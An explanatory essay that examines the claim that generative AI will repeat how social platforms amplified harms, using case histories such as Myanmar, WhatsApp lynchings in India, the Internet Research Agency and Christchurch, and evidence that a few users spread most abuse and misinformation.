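# How social platforms amplified societal harms, and what generative AI adds

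## What is the claim that generative AI repeats what social media did?

Social media platforms are services, such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, on which users publish to one another and a company decides what each user sees. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Soon after the public got access to it in 2022, politicians, researchers and campaigners began to argue that it would repeat the platforms' history by spreading fast, serving people who hate, deceive and abuse along with everyone else, and escaping regulation until the damage was plain. Senator Richard Blumenthal told a US Senate hearing on AI in May 2023 that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media". Carlton and Neikrie (2023) quoted the remark in *To Move Forward with AI*, arguing that lawmakers should apply the lessons of social media reform to AI.

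### Platforms, feeds and generators

A feed is the ordered list of posts that a user sees on opening a platform. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. Most large platforms now rank posts by engagement instead, meaning user actions that a company can count, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains the procedure. Software estimates how likely the user is to engage with each post that could appear, then sorts the posts from the highest estimate to the lowest. Facebook has combined likes, reactions, comments and reshares into one score, while YouTube has used how long it expects a person to watch. Companies use engagement because it gives them immediate feedback on every post, whereas nobody has a good way to measure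 how showing one post affects a user's loyalty over the years. The order matters because people rarely reach the end of their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in theirs.

Narayanan also distinguishes three ways a post can spread. It can go to the people who follow its author. Those followers can reshare it with their own followers, who can do the same, which is what "going viral" means. Or software can recommend it to strangers who seem likely to engage with it, as TikTok's main page does. Over two decades, the large platforms have moved from following, through resharing, towards recommendation by software.

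Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules or the law and then removing, limiting or labelling them. Platforms do most of it after publication. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, points out that developers of generative AI train a model to refuse certain requests, so moderation happens before anyone sees the output, and users may not notice it. Appel also lists a difference that matters more for the argument, which is that a chatbot talks with one person at a time and doesn't connect users to each other. A generator therefore has no audience of its own, and a deepfake made with it (realistic fabricated media showing a real person doing or saying what they did not) reaches the public only when somebody posts it.

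### From the News Feed to ChatGPT

Facebook launched its News Feed on 5 September 2006 (Nieman Lab, *Happy birthday, Facebook!*, 2019). Until then, users had to visit friends' profiles to learn what they were doing. According to Kessler (2026), in *How Facebook's News Feed introduced the age of the algorithm*, the company's growth had stalled. Tens of thousands of users joined a group demanding the old system back, but Mark Zuckerberg kept the feed because people were spending more time on the site. The World Economic Forum's *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old* (2016) dates the algorithm for ordering status updates to 2009. The Like button also arrived in 2009, according to Silicon Republic's *How old do you feel now*, and gave the company a simple reaction to count. Neither Facebook nor Twitter had resharing at first, Narayanan notes, and Twitter introduced a ranked feed only in 2016.

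For the first half of this period, the platforms got very good press. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who travelled through the Middle East during the 2011 Arab uprisings, writes in *How social media took us from Tahrir Square to Donald Trump* (2018) that protesters in Cairo told her they would win as long as they had the internet and smartphones. She shared their optimism, and Twitter recirculated one of her talks in a call for job applicants. After the 2012 US election, she warned that campaigns could use personal data to privately send each voter a different message. The data director of Barack Obama's campaign called such worries "malarkey".

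Nieman Lab's history describes how opinion turned against Facebook after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2016 and people looked for reasons, without claiming that Facebook decided the result. By 2018, Tufekci could point to Russian interference in that election, rising polarization and a UN report that cited Facebook over the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar.

Public image generators, including DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, followed in 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, and six months later the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt warned about combining generative AI with social media in *AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic* (2023). By October 2026, more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

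### The argument in steps

Few writers lay the argument out in full. Put together from several of them, it runs like this:

1. Connecting everybody gives people who mean harm an audience and partners.
2. Platform companies earn money from attention, so their feeds reward posts that provoke.
3. Safeguards arrive after the harm has spread.
4. Generative AI makes harmful content cheaper to produce, and the content enters the same networks.
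5. So the harms grow.

The claim about connection is empirical. Haidt's *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy* includes a passage by Schmidt, from a draft of their joint essay, which says that most people in the industry thought connecting everyone was good in itself and failed to see how much damage "a small number of trolls, foreign agents, and domestic jerks" could do with a megaphone. The part about finding partners comes from Tufekci, who first meant it as praise. She observed that social media let people who had thought they were alone in their dissent discover that they were not, and this can happen whether or not the dissent is admirable. Evidence that abusers and extremists would have found each other just as well without the platforms would count against the claim, as would evidence that places where more people use them are no more violent than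 otherwise similar places. A rise in visible abuse is weak evidence by itself, because platforms also expose abuse that used to go unseen.

Few dispute that platforms depend on attention, but whether provocative posts attract more of it needs testing. The obvious test is to compare what a ranked feed and a chronological feed would show the same person. If ranked feeds were no more hostile, the premise that provocation attracts attention would be doubtful. If they were more hostile but people on reflection wanted that, the audience would be at least as much at fault as the platform. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter, found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking picked for them, and that ranking by users' stated preferences instead reduced angry and partisan content. Narayanan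 thinks the choice between blaming users and blaming algorithms is a false one, since each keeps adapting to the other.

Whether a safeguard came late depends partly on its date and partly on a judgement about how soon it was needed. Associated Press' *A Reckoning on Social Media Addiction Came Late for Many Kids* (2026) compares when two companies introduced accounts for teenagers. Meta bought Instagram in 2012 and introduced restricted teen accounts in 2024. OpenAI introduced teen accounts in August 2026, a little under four years after launching ChatGPT. The news agency concludes that AI companies are moving "somewhat more quickly". That is true of the number of years they took, but less clear if speed is measured by how many people were already using the product, because ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by the time the accounts appeared.

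Outside scrutiny of AI companies follows the social media pattern more closely. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026), Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, recalls how platforms voluntarily gave researchers access and then withdrew it. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. AI companies now test their own models, and Belli finds that even the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 rely mainly on self-assessment. Rules that worked before the harm became common would refute the claim that generative AI repeats what social media did, but Kessler doubts that governments will manage to make them.

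Another objection is that earlier safeguards might not have been good ones. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that many of the nearly 100 chatbot bills in US states copy approaches that were ineffective for social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. If that is right, adopting the same measures sooner would achieve little.

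The step about generative AI joins two claims. The first is that the tools cut the cost of making content, which hardly anyone denies. The second concerns social networks. In 2023, Carlton and Neikrie could already point to Snapchat, which had put a chatbot at the top of subscribers' friend lists, and to Meta and YouTube, which were planning generative tools for their platforms. This step would be weaker if fabricated material stayed marginal on the platforms or merely replaced the cruder fakes that people shared before.

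The conclusion is a forecast that does not follow from the four premises alone. It also requires assuming that a shortage of content was limiting the harm, and that filters, laws and ordinary suspicion will not improve as fast as the fakes. Someone can accept all four premises and still expect no increase in harm if liars already had enough material and were limited only by how many people would believe them.

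### Schneier and Sanders's version

In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that AI shares five attributes through which social media harmed society: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. They say that none of these is inherently evil, and that the harm depends on who exploits them and how.

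Advertising became the web's business model largely by accident, because early users had no easy way to make small payments and expected things to be free. It led platforms to put engagement first. Schneier and Sanders feared that chatbot users would be unable to tell whether a product came up because it was a good answer or because its maker had paid. In early 2024, chatbot advertising was still mostly a prediction, and Appel could list subscriptions as a way AI companies differed from platforms. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By October it offered them in 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had bought them. The company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported annualized ad revenue of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, alongside income from subscriptions and business customers. OpenAI has therefore adopted the platforms' business model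 at least in part, but these sales figures don't show whether payments secretly influence ChatGPT's recommendations.

Advertising leads to surveillance because advertisers pay more to reach people a company knows a lot about. Schneier and Sanders expect a personal AI assistant to need even more intimate knowledge of its users than a platform does. Belli adds that people tell a chatbot their medical history directly, while a platform has to infer facts such as dog ownership from their clicks.

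Virality is the attribute closest to the five-step argument. Generative AI can produce endless falsehoods on any topic, and automated accounts can share them to make a fringe opinion look popular. Schneier and Sanders cite Indiana University researchers who found a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to run on ChatGPT.

They use "lock-in" to mean the cost of leaving. Quitting Facebook means losing touch with friends, and quitting an assistant would mean starting again with one that knows nothing about you. They expect monopolization to follow, with a few firms coming to dominate and then exploiting the users who cannot leave. The parallel looks weaker here. Facebook became dominant because each new member made it more useful to the others, and a chatbot that does not connect its users lacks that advantage, though it may have others.

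Four of the five attributes concern how AI companies may treat their own customers, with the chatbot as the next platform. The five-step argument concerns what generated material does on existing platforms. A count of deepfakes on Facebook has no bearing on whether ChatGPT's ads distort its answers, though people often confuse the two concerns. Schneier and Sanders wrote in 2024 that the one big difference between AI and social media was that "it's not too late". *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (2025) sets out choices still open to courts, legislatures and users, including a federal privacy law and state taxes on AI companies.

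Haidt and Schmidt focus more on children and democracy. They predict that AI will make social media more addictive for the young, fill public debate with garbage, let companies and foreign agents manipulate people through artificial influencers, and strengthen authoritarian states against divided democracies. Sayash Kapoor and Narayanan, in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023), are the sceptics of the group. They argue that the hard part of disinformation is distributing it, which generative AI does not make easier, and they worry instead about fabricated sexual images and voice-cloning scams.

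### Three meanings of "amplify"

Nearly everyone in this debate says that platforms "amplify" harm, but the word covers three different effects. Suppose a false rumour accuses a minority of poisoning a town's water. A platform may show the rumour to more people than would otherwise have seen it. It may lead people who were already attacking members of the minority to do so more often or more brutally. Or it may lead people who would never otherwise have attacked anyone to become violent.

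Only reach is fairly easy to measure, and even reach needs a baseline. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept 1% of users on the chronological one. *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) describes how researchers used this split to calculate an amplification ratio, which is the reach of a set of tweets among users with the ranked feed divided by their reach among users without it. If a politician's tweets reach 12% of users with the ranked feed and 8% of those without it, the ratio is 1.5. But a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often and has no defence against spam, so it isn't a neutral baseline. On YouTube, a list of every new video in order of upload would be useless. *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021), by the legal scholar Daphne Keller, avoids the problem by defining amplification more broadly, as any feature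 that increases exposure beyond basic hosting and transmission. EU DisinfoLab's *Mapping Algorithmic Amplification* (2025) reports that no universal definition exists, and attributes this to platforms' unwillingness to define or disclose how their systems work.

All of these definitions concern exposure. A finding that ranking doubled the reach of hostile posts doesn't show whether any reader behaved worse afterwards. Counts of attacks come closer to the harm, but a town's total rises by the same amount whether five habitual attackers strike twice as often or five newcomers join them. Researchers seldom have the individual records needed to tell those cases apart. The remedies also differ, since banning a handful of accounts may stop the habitual attackers but do little about a feed that keeps drawing in new ones. Content can also do serious harm without spreading, as when a man fabricates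 a sexual image of a colleague and sends it only to her as a threat.

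## What harms were traced to the platforms before generative AI?

People who expect generative AI to repeat the platforms' history usually have particular disasters in mind. The worst was in Myanmar, where the army drove out most of the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority, in 2017, after hatred of them had circulated on Facebook for years. Three other cases come up almost as often: WhatsApp rumours that led to lynchings in India, a Russian company's attempt to influence US voters in 2016, and the video that a gunman broadcast from a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. A platform played some part in all four, but how much it contributed varied considerably.

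### Myanmar comes online

The persecution of the Rohingya predates Facebook. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice reviewed laws that restricted their citizenship, marriages and births. The army had run the country or heavily influenced its governments since independence, and it had a long record of attacking civilians from other minorities too. Erin Kissane notes in *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* (2023) that violence in 2012 displaced about 140,000 Rohingya. Few people in Myanmar were online at the time.

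Facebook arrived in Myanmar in 2011, and its owner, now called Meta, arranged for phone companies to sell handsets with the app already installed, according to a lawsuit later brought by Rohingya refugees. In 2016 the country's largest phone company launched Free Basics, Facebook's stripped-down internet service without data charges, along with a version of Facebook that charged for pictures but not text. Kissane reports that monthly Facebook users rose from a little over 7 million in 2015 to at least 15 million in 2017, in a country of more than 50 million. Under military rule people had relied on rumour for news. Many now got it from Facebook, where extremist Buddhist monks and their supporters were already active.

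By 2013 visitors could see the effect. A taxi driver told the writer Faine Greenwood that he had joined Facebook and was learning about "all the bad things the Bengalis had been doing". The term "Bengalis" treats the Rohingya as foreigners. Matt Schissler, one of several people who later warned the company, heard similar stories from Buddhist friends. That year one of them, a journalist, showed him a video as proof of a Muslim plot to attack the country. Somebody had dubbed threatening Burmese speech over unrelated footage. Schissler could tell at once that the video was edited, but the journalist believed it.

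The warnings continued for years and came from Burmese civil society groups, foreign researchers and even the government, which blamed one riot on incitement on Facebook and blocked the site to stop it. Facebook had almost nobody to act on these warnings. Kissane counts a single Burmese-speaking moderator for several years and four by the end of 2015, or roughly 1.8 million monthly users each. Reuters' *Inside Facebook's Myanmar Operation* counts two in early 2015 and says most people reviewing Burmese posts before then spoke English. Kissane says local groups helped Facebook translate its rules and reporting system, but the refugees' lawsuit alleges that users could still report posts only in English. According to *An Ugly Truth*, a 2021 book by the reporters Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang that Kissane draws on, nobody at Facebook was responsible for checking whether a new country had moderators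 who knew its language and politics.

### The army's pages

Some of the hatred was spontaneous, but a good deal of it came from the army. In *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence for prosecutions, traced 43 Facebook pages to a single network with clear ties to the military. It found that the pages often shared administrators and posted from the same internet addresses. Most had no visible connection to the army, and some offered celebrity news. The mechanism counted 10,485 items of hate speech on the pages between July and December 2017, or about 57 a day, according to the Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024).

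According to a press investigation excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar military were prime operatives behind systemic highly secretive Facebook campaign*, hundreds of military personnel set up fake accounts and entertainment pages, built an audience for them, and then flooded them with inflammatory posts at peak viewing hours. They worked in shifts from bases near the capital. The account relies on five anonymous sources, but the UN mechanism's later analysis of the pages is consistent with it.

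Some people spread such messages openly. In autumn 2016 Tun Lwin, a weather forecaster with more than 1.5 million followers, called on the people of Myanmar to unite and secure the "west gate", meaning the border with Bangladesh. He wrote that the country "does not tolerate invaders". The post, which was still online in August 2018, drew 47,000 reactions and nearly 10,000 shares, and commenters called for the Rohingya to be eradicated.

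### Violence, and an admission

On 25 August 2017 fighters from the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, an insurgent group, attacked about 30 security posts. Myanmar's army responded with what it called clearance operations. Human Rights Watch's *Critical Hearings in Rohingya Genocide Case* (2026) describes a campaign of massacres, rape and arson that forced more than 700,000 people to flee to Bangladesh. By Kissane's figures, that was over 80% of the Rohingya who had been living in Rakhine State. ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026) reports that the International Court of Justice accepted an estimate that Myanmar's forces killed about 10,000 people.

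The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar criticized Facebook but left open how far it had contributed to violence, although people often quote the mission as having settled the company's guilt. Its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role". The mission's written report, published later that year, described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate, in a country where most users took Facebook to be the internet, and called the company's response slow and ineffective. But it said that the extent to which posts and messages had led to actual violence still needed independent examination.

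Facebook removed the 43 pages in August 2018, a year after the killing began. It took down six for involvement in human rights violations and 37 for concealing who ran them. In November it published an assessment by an outside consultancy and agreed that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence, but it didn't concede that doing more would have reduced the violence. The 2018 removals also left another covert network in place. DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020) describes this network, which Facebook took down in April 2020 and attributed to the Myanmar police. Many of its pages and accounts had been used to stir up hostility since before the 2017 attacks.

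### What the courts decided

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it had found a state responsible for that crime. As Solomon (2026) explains in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?*, the judges treated the army's hate campaign, including its Facebook network, as part of the circumstantial evidence that the state intended to destroy the Rohingya. They held that the campaign, together with discriminatory laws, had "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". They rejected, by fourteen votes to one, the separate claim that the posts were direct and public incitement to genocide. The court hears only disputes between states, so it could not rule on Meta's conduct.

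Rohingya refugees sued Meta in the United States in a class action seeking at least $150 billion. The Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) sets out their argument that Facebook's ranking gave hateful posts more exposure because users reacted to them, and that the reactions taught people to write more such posts. The judges give the example of a user who posts a recipe for fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The conspiracy story gets the likes and angry comments, so the software shows it to more people, and the user learns to write more posts like it.

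A district court dismissed the case before trial because the plaintiffs had sued too late. On 28 April 2026 the appeals court upheld the dismissal, but based its decision on Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects online companies from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. Under the court's precedents, choosing which posts to show counts as publishing, though all three judges said those precedents stretch the law too far. Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* that the plaintiffs had asked the full court to rehear the case and that Meta was opposing the request in June 2026. Neither court has weighed evidence on whether Facebook's design made the violence worse.

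### How much of it was Facebook?

Facebook's own decisions account for much of the harm in Myanmar. It pursued growth in a country with recent communal violence, made its service the cheapest way to get online, and left moderation to a handful of people. Nothing about the technology prevented it from hiring Burmese speakers in 2013. The role of ranking is harder to establish. Amnesty International (2022) concluded that Facebook's algorithms actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya, which is likely given how engagement-based ranking works. But there is no public comparison of ranked and chronological feeds for Myanmar like the one Twitter did, so nobody outside the company can say how much further the posts travelled because of ranking.

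The same ranking software also ran in countries where no genocide followed. The refugees' lawyers argued that people in Myanmar were unusually vulnerable because they had little experience of judging what they read online. If that is right, and it may well be, ranking did its damage only in combination with sudden internet access, absent moderators and an army that wanted the Rohingya gone.

The army probably didn't need Facebook to burn villages. Its soldiers acted under orders, and it had treated civilians in other regions brutally without any help from social media. But Facebook could plausibly have changed the behaviour of everyone else. Civilians took part in the attacks, and *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), an online guide to the judgment, reports that the court found Myanmar had done nothing to hold them back. Some may have joined in because of what they had read,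 and some people who might have objected may have stayed quiet. In terms of the three meanings of "amplify", there is solid evidence from Myanmar of wide reach, reasonable grounds for thinking that posts encouraged people who were already hostile, and very little evidence of how many peaceful people became violent.

Moderation in Myanmar has improved since 2015 but is still far from reliable. In 2026, Human Rights Myanmar tracked more than 600 hateful posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. Half of the Facebook posts disappeared while the group was tracking them. It reported the rest and appealed, but most stayed up.

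### Lynchings in India

WhatsApp has no ranked feed for private messages. A message goes to the people its sender chooses, and encryption prevents the company from reading it. Yet in 2017 and 2018, mobs across India killed at least two dozen people after rumours about gangs of child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. One widely shared clip appeared to show a man on a motorcycle snatching a child. It came from a Pakistani child-safety film, and someone had cut the ending, in which the child is returned. On 1 July 2018, villagers in Rainpada, in the state of Maharashtra, beat five strangers to death.

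Rumours about kidnappers spread easily in India because the app had a forward button and large groups, and because a forwarded message arrived from a friend with no trace of where it began. Engagement-based ranking can't explain the spread. Nor was there an organised force behind the rumours, as there was with the army in Myanmar, and most people who passed the warnings on seem to have thought they were protecting children. India had seen panics about kidnappers and mob killings before smartphones, so some attacks would probably have happened anyway, but a rumour takes much longer to reach another state by word of mouth.

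WhatsApp responded in July 2018 by labelling forwarded messages and limiting users in India to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. It extended the limit to the rest of the world in January 2019. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo et al., 2019) simulated the spread of messages through public groups and found that such limits slow a rumour considerably but don't stop a very popular one. A delay could still save lives if it gives the police time to reach a village. It is uncertain whether the limits saved lives in India, because the authorities were making arrests and running awareness campaigns in the same months, and because the messages were private, which makes it very difficult to check what people received.

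### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that paid staff to pose as Americans online. Its employees ran pages for Texan secessionists, Black activists, Christians and Muslims, among others, before and after the 2016 US presidential election. Facebook told Congress that the posts might have reached 126 million people. In May 2016, two of the agency's pages promoted opposing rallies at the same time outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and real people turned up to both.

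The figure of 126 million did much to convince the public that the operation had been powerful, but it counts everyone who might have had at least one of the posts in their feed over about two years, amid thousands of others. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to the Twitter accounts those people followed. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures to the agency's posts, and strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, saw the most. Posts from ordinary news media and US politicians vastly outnumbered the Russian ones. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. Bail and colleagues (2020) had earlier found no substantial change in the political attitudes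 of Twitter users who interacted with the agency's accounts in late 2017.

These results don't cover Facebook, Instagram, or the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from the Democrats and released in a separate operation. A survey of this size could also miss an effect small enough to matter only in a very close state. Still, the results are the best evidence on how the agency's posts affected voters, and they suggest that the posts had very little effect. The platforms gave a foreign company easy access to American audiences, and the company used it energetically, but the election would probably have gone the same way without its posts. This is perhaps the most useful of the four cases for forecasts about generative AI, because a large supply of deceptive posts reached a huge audience and apparently changed few minds.

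### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and streamed the first attack on Facebook Live. Facebook said afterwards that fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast live, and that about 4,000 had seen the video by the time the company removed it. The first user complaint came 12 minutes after the stream ended.

By then someone had posted a link to a copy of the video on 8chan, a message board popular with the far right. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the next 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of those as users tried to upload them, so up to 300,000 were posted before being removed. Software can recognise exact copies of a known video fairly easily, but it missed versions that people had cropped, added logos to or filmed from a screen. Some people did this to evade detection, while others were re-recording a news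 broadcast.

Removing the original quickly was therefore not enough, because sympathisers and curious viewers copied it. Facebook had given the killer his audience by allowing anyone to broadcast live without delay. He had planned the attack for a long time and might well have carried it out without a camera, but he clearly staged it to be watched. The platforms may also have influenced him earlier. New Zealand's Royal Commission reported in 2020 that he described YouTube as a far more significant source of information and inspiration than extreme right-wing websites, though his account of himself deserves some caution.

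### What a case history can prove

Cases are good evidence of what a company knew and when. The Myanmar case, for example, shows that Facebook had been warned. Cases can also reveal who was behind a campaign and how it worked, as shared administrators and internet addresses did for the army's pages. Both kinds of evidence are important for deciding who is to blame.

Case histories are weak evidence on whether the harm would have happened without the platform, because nobody can observe Myanmar in 2017 without Facebook. Writers also choose these cases because they ended in disaster. A fair test would include countries that came online just as fast, with just as few moderators, and had no massacre, but hardly anyone writes histories of those.

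Timing can also mislead. The researcher Raymond Serrato analysed 15,000 posts from a Facebook group of 55,000 supporters of Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist movement, and found that interactions with its posts jumped by 200% on 24 and 25 August 2017, when the insurgents attacked. The posts may have helped people accept what the army did next, but the jump was a reaction to violence. Facebook posts also survive, whereas the sermons, speeches and anonymous Bluetooth messages that spread the same hatred mostly do not, which can make Facebook's role seem larger than it was. Statistical studies of hate crime try to avoid these problems by comparing many places with more and less social media use.

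The same caution applies to the benefits. Kissane quotes a tea farmer in Shan State whose town got a mobile mast in 2014. Two years later, a local charity demonstrated an app that let him see the weather forecast and the prices in big towns, so brokers could no longer cheat him. This gain came from the mast and the app, and shouldn't be credited to Facebook simply because it was expanding at the time. Other benefits can be credited more clearly to the platforms. In July 2016 Diamond Reynolds used Facebook Live, the tool that the Christchurch gunman would later use, to broadcast her boyfriend Philando Castile dying after a police officer in Minnesota had shot him. Within days of seizing power in February 2021, Myanmar's army ordered phone companies to block Facebook, as opponents of the coup were using the site to organise protests.

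## How does connecting people help the few who mean harm?

The WhatsApp rumours in India spread without a ranked feed, so ranking can't be the only reason harm grew on the platforms. Connection itself also contributes, because when almost anyone can contact almost anyone else, people who mean harm can reach allies and victims they could never have found in their own town.

### Rare people find one another

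Suppose one person in 100,000 shares some harmful interest. A town of 50,000 would have 0.5 such people on average. The chance that it has two or more is about 9%, and they would still have to find each other without alarming the neighbours. A network of 3 billion would have 30,000 on average, and many of them can find each other through a group name or a search term, even though the interest is no more common than before.

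Counting possible pairs is another way to measure a network's growth, but it greatly overstates real contact. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each person can pair with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. The town has about 1.25 billion possible pairs and the network about 4.5 billion billion, so 60,000 times as many people make 3.6 billion times as many pairs. Most pairs of users share no language or have nothing to say to each other, and nobody has time for more than a tiny fraction of the people available. If everyone keeps up with 200 others, doubling the membership only doubles the contacts. Someone with a rare interest also needs only a few dozen of the 30,000.

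Kidflix, a child sexual abuse site on the dark web (a part of the internet reached through software that hides users' locations), shows how big such a gathering can get. According to the Council of Europe's *Albania, Germany and others*, it drew 1.8 million users between April 2022 and March 2025, when German and Dutch authorities seized a server with about 72,000 videos. Some people may have held several accounts, but an interest in child sexual abuse is evidently still far more common than one in 100,000.

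People with rare diseases find each other in the same way, and for most rare interests this is a clear gain. But a patients' group mainly affects its own members, while one abuser can have many victims.

### Victims at almost no cost

A swindler who worked by post had to buy a stamp for every letter, so a trick that fooled one person in 10,000 lost money. Online, a million messages cost almost nothing, and the same trick finds 100 victims. Schemes that nearly everyone ignores are therefore profitable, and whole businesses now run them. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company took down 10.9 million accounts in 2025 that were linked to scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's platforms also sent more than 660,000 reports of inappropriate interactions with children to the US clearing house for such cases. A report is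 not proof of a crime, and one offender can generate several, but an adult confined to one neighbourhood could not have approached children on anything like this scale.

Individuals can operate on a scale that once took an organisation. *Operation Alice Exposes Fraudulent CSAM Platform* (Riehle, 2026) describes one person who ran more than 373,000 dark-web addresses, over 90,000 of which advertised child sexual abuse material for sale. In October, Eurojust (2026), the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, announced the end of a ransomware group behind almost 1,000 attacks worldwide. Investigators identified a 16-year-old as its main operator. Neither case involved a social platform, so both are evidence about the internet in general. Social platforms also give offenders a directory of potential victims.

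### Approval, methods and targets

A group can make its members worse than they would be alone, most obviously by applauding conduct that would lose them friends offline. 764 is a loose online network whose members coerce children into harming themselves and producing sexual images. *Prosecuting 764*, a university brief on US federal cases, reports that many groups of this kind encourage members to livestream the abuse or share videos of it. An FBI official quoted in ABC7 Chicago's *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* said that doing the most harm was "sort of a badge of honor" and raised a member's standing.

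Groups also spread methods. Once one member works out how to crop a banned video so that the filters miss it, the others can easily do the same.

Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues measured how groups choose targets on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion communities. In *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (2018), they searched 40 months of posts for ones that linked to a discussion in another community. They counted a "mobilization" when the link brought in more commenters from the first community than a comparable discussion received, and a conflict when the linking post was also hostile. In one example, a member of a conspiracy-theory community told the others to look at the "brainwashed idiots" in a community about documentaries, and several went there to post angry comments.

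The study found 1,809 conflicts in which members of one online community followed a link to a discussion in another and attacked people there. Very active members tended to post the link, while much less active ones carried out the attack, often ganging up on a few defenders. Afterwards, the defenders took less part in their own community. Most of the attackers might never have visited the discussion without the link.

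### Anonymity and borders

The fear of punishment depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. In the Kidflix case, police forces from over 35 countries had identified nearly 1,400 suspects, fewer than one for every thousand users, and arrested at least 79. Police took even longer to deal with the 373,000 dark-web addresses, beginning their investigation in mid-2021 and acting in March 2026, with 23 countries taking part, according to Security Affairs' *International police Operation Alice take down 373,000 dark web sites exploiting children*. The operator was in China, and the 440 customers they identified were spread around the world.

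Gathering in one place is risky for offenders, because a single seized server can expose hundreds of them. Police found the 440 customers while pursuing one operator. But each suspect needs a separate case, often in another country and under different laws, and most police forces have more urgent local work. Anonymity protects dissidents and abuse victims as well as criminals, so abolishing it would remove that protection from people who need it.

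### How few people cause the harm?

If these mechanisms matter, a small number of people should account for a large share of the damage. The usual evidence is the Reddit study, which found that less than 1% of the communities that posted links started 74% of the conflicts, and less than 0.1% started 38%. These figures have weaknesses. The software that judged whether a post was hostile was right only about 80% of the time, so some of the 1,809 conflicts are probably mislabelled. Big communities also start more of everything. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018), which used a different method, found that 77.2% of conflicts ran in both directions and that most of those involving large communities were minor.

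Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, matched 664,391 registered US voters to their Twitter accounts. During the 2020 election, 2,107 of them (0.3%) posted 80% of the group's links to fake news sites. About 5% of the voters followed at least one of these "supersharers", who supplied nearly a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. Few supersharers were bots. Their average age was 58, and they mostly shared by repeatedly pressing the retweet button.

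But a small share of people does most of the political posting of every kind. In the same panel, 11,199 people, or 1.7%, posted 80% of the links to genuine political news. Fake news was therefore about five times as concentrated as real news, which is a big difference but much smaller than the 0.3% figure suggests on its own. The researchers also didn't know why the supersharers posted fake news. Many may have believed what they posted, in which case they caused harm without intending to.

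Newer studies mostly agree that a few accounts spread much of the false news. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found that ten accounts posted 62% of the links to low-credibility sites on Bluesky, a smaller rival to Twitter, though such links made up only 0.08% of all posts. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026) also found a few prolific creators at the top of its ranking of misinformation spreaders.

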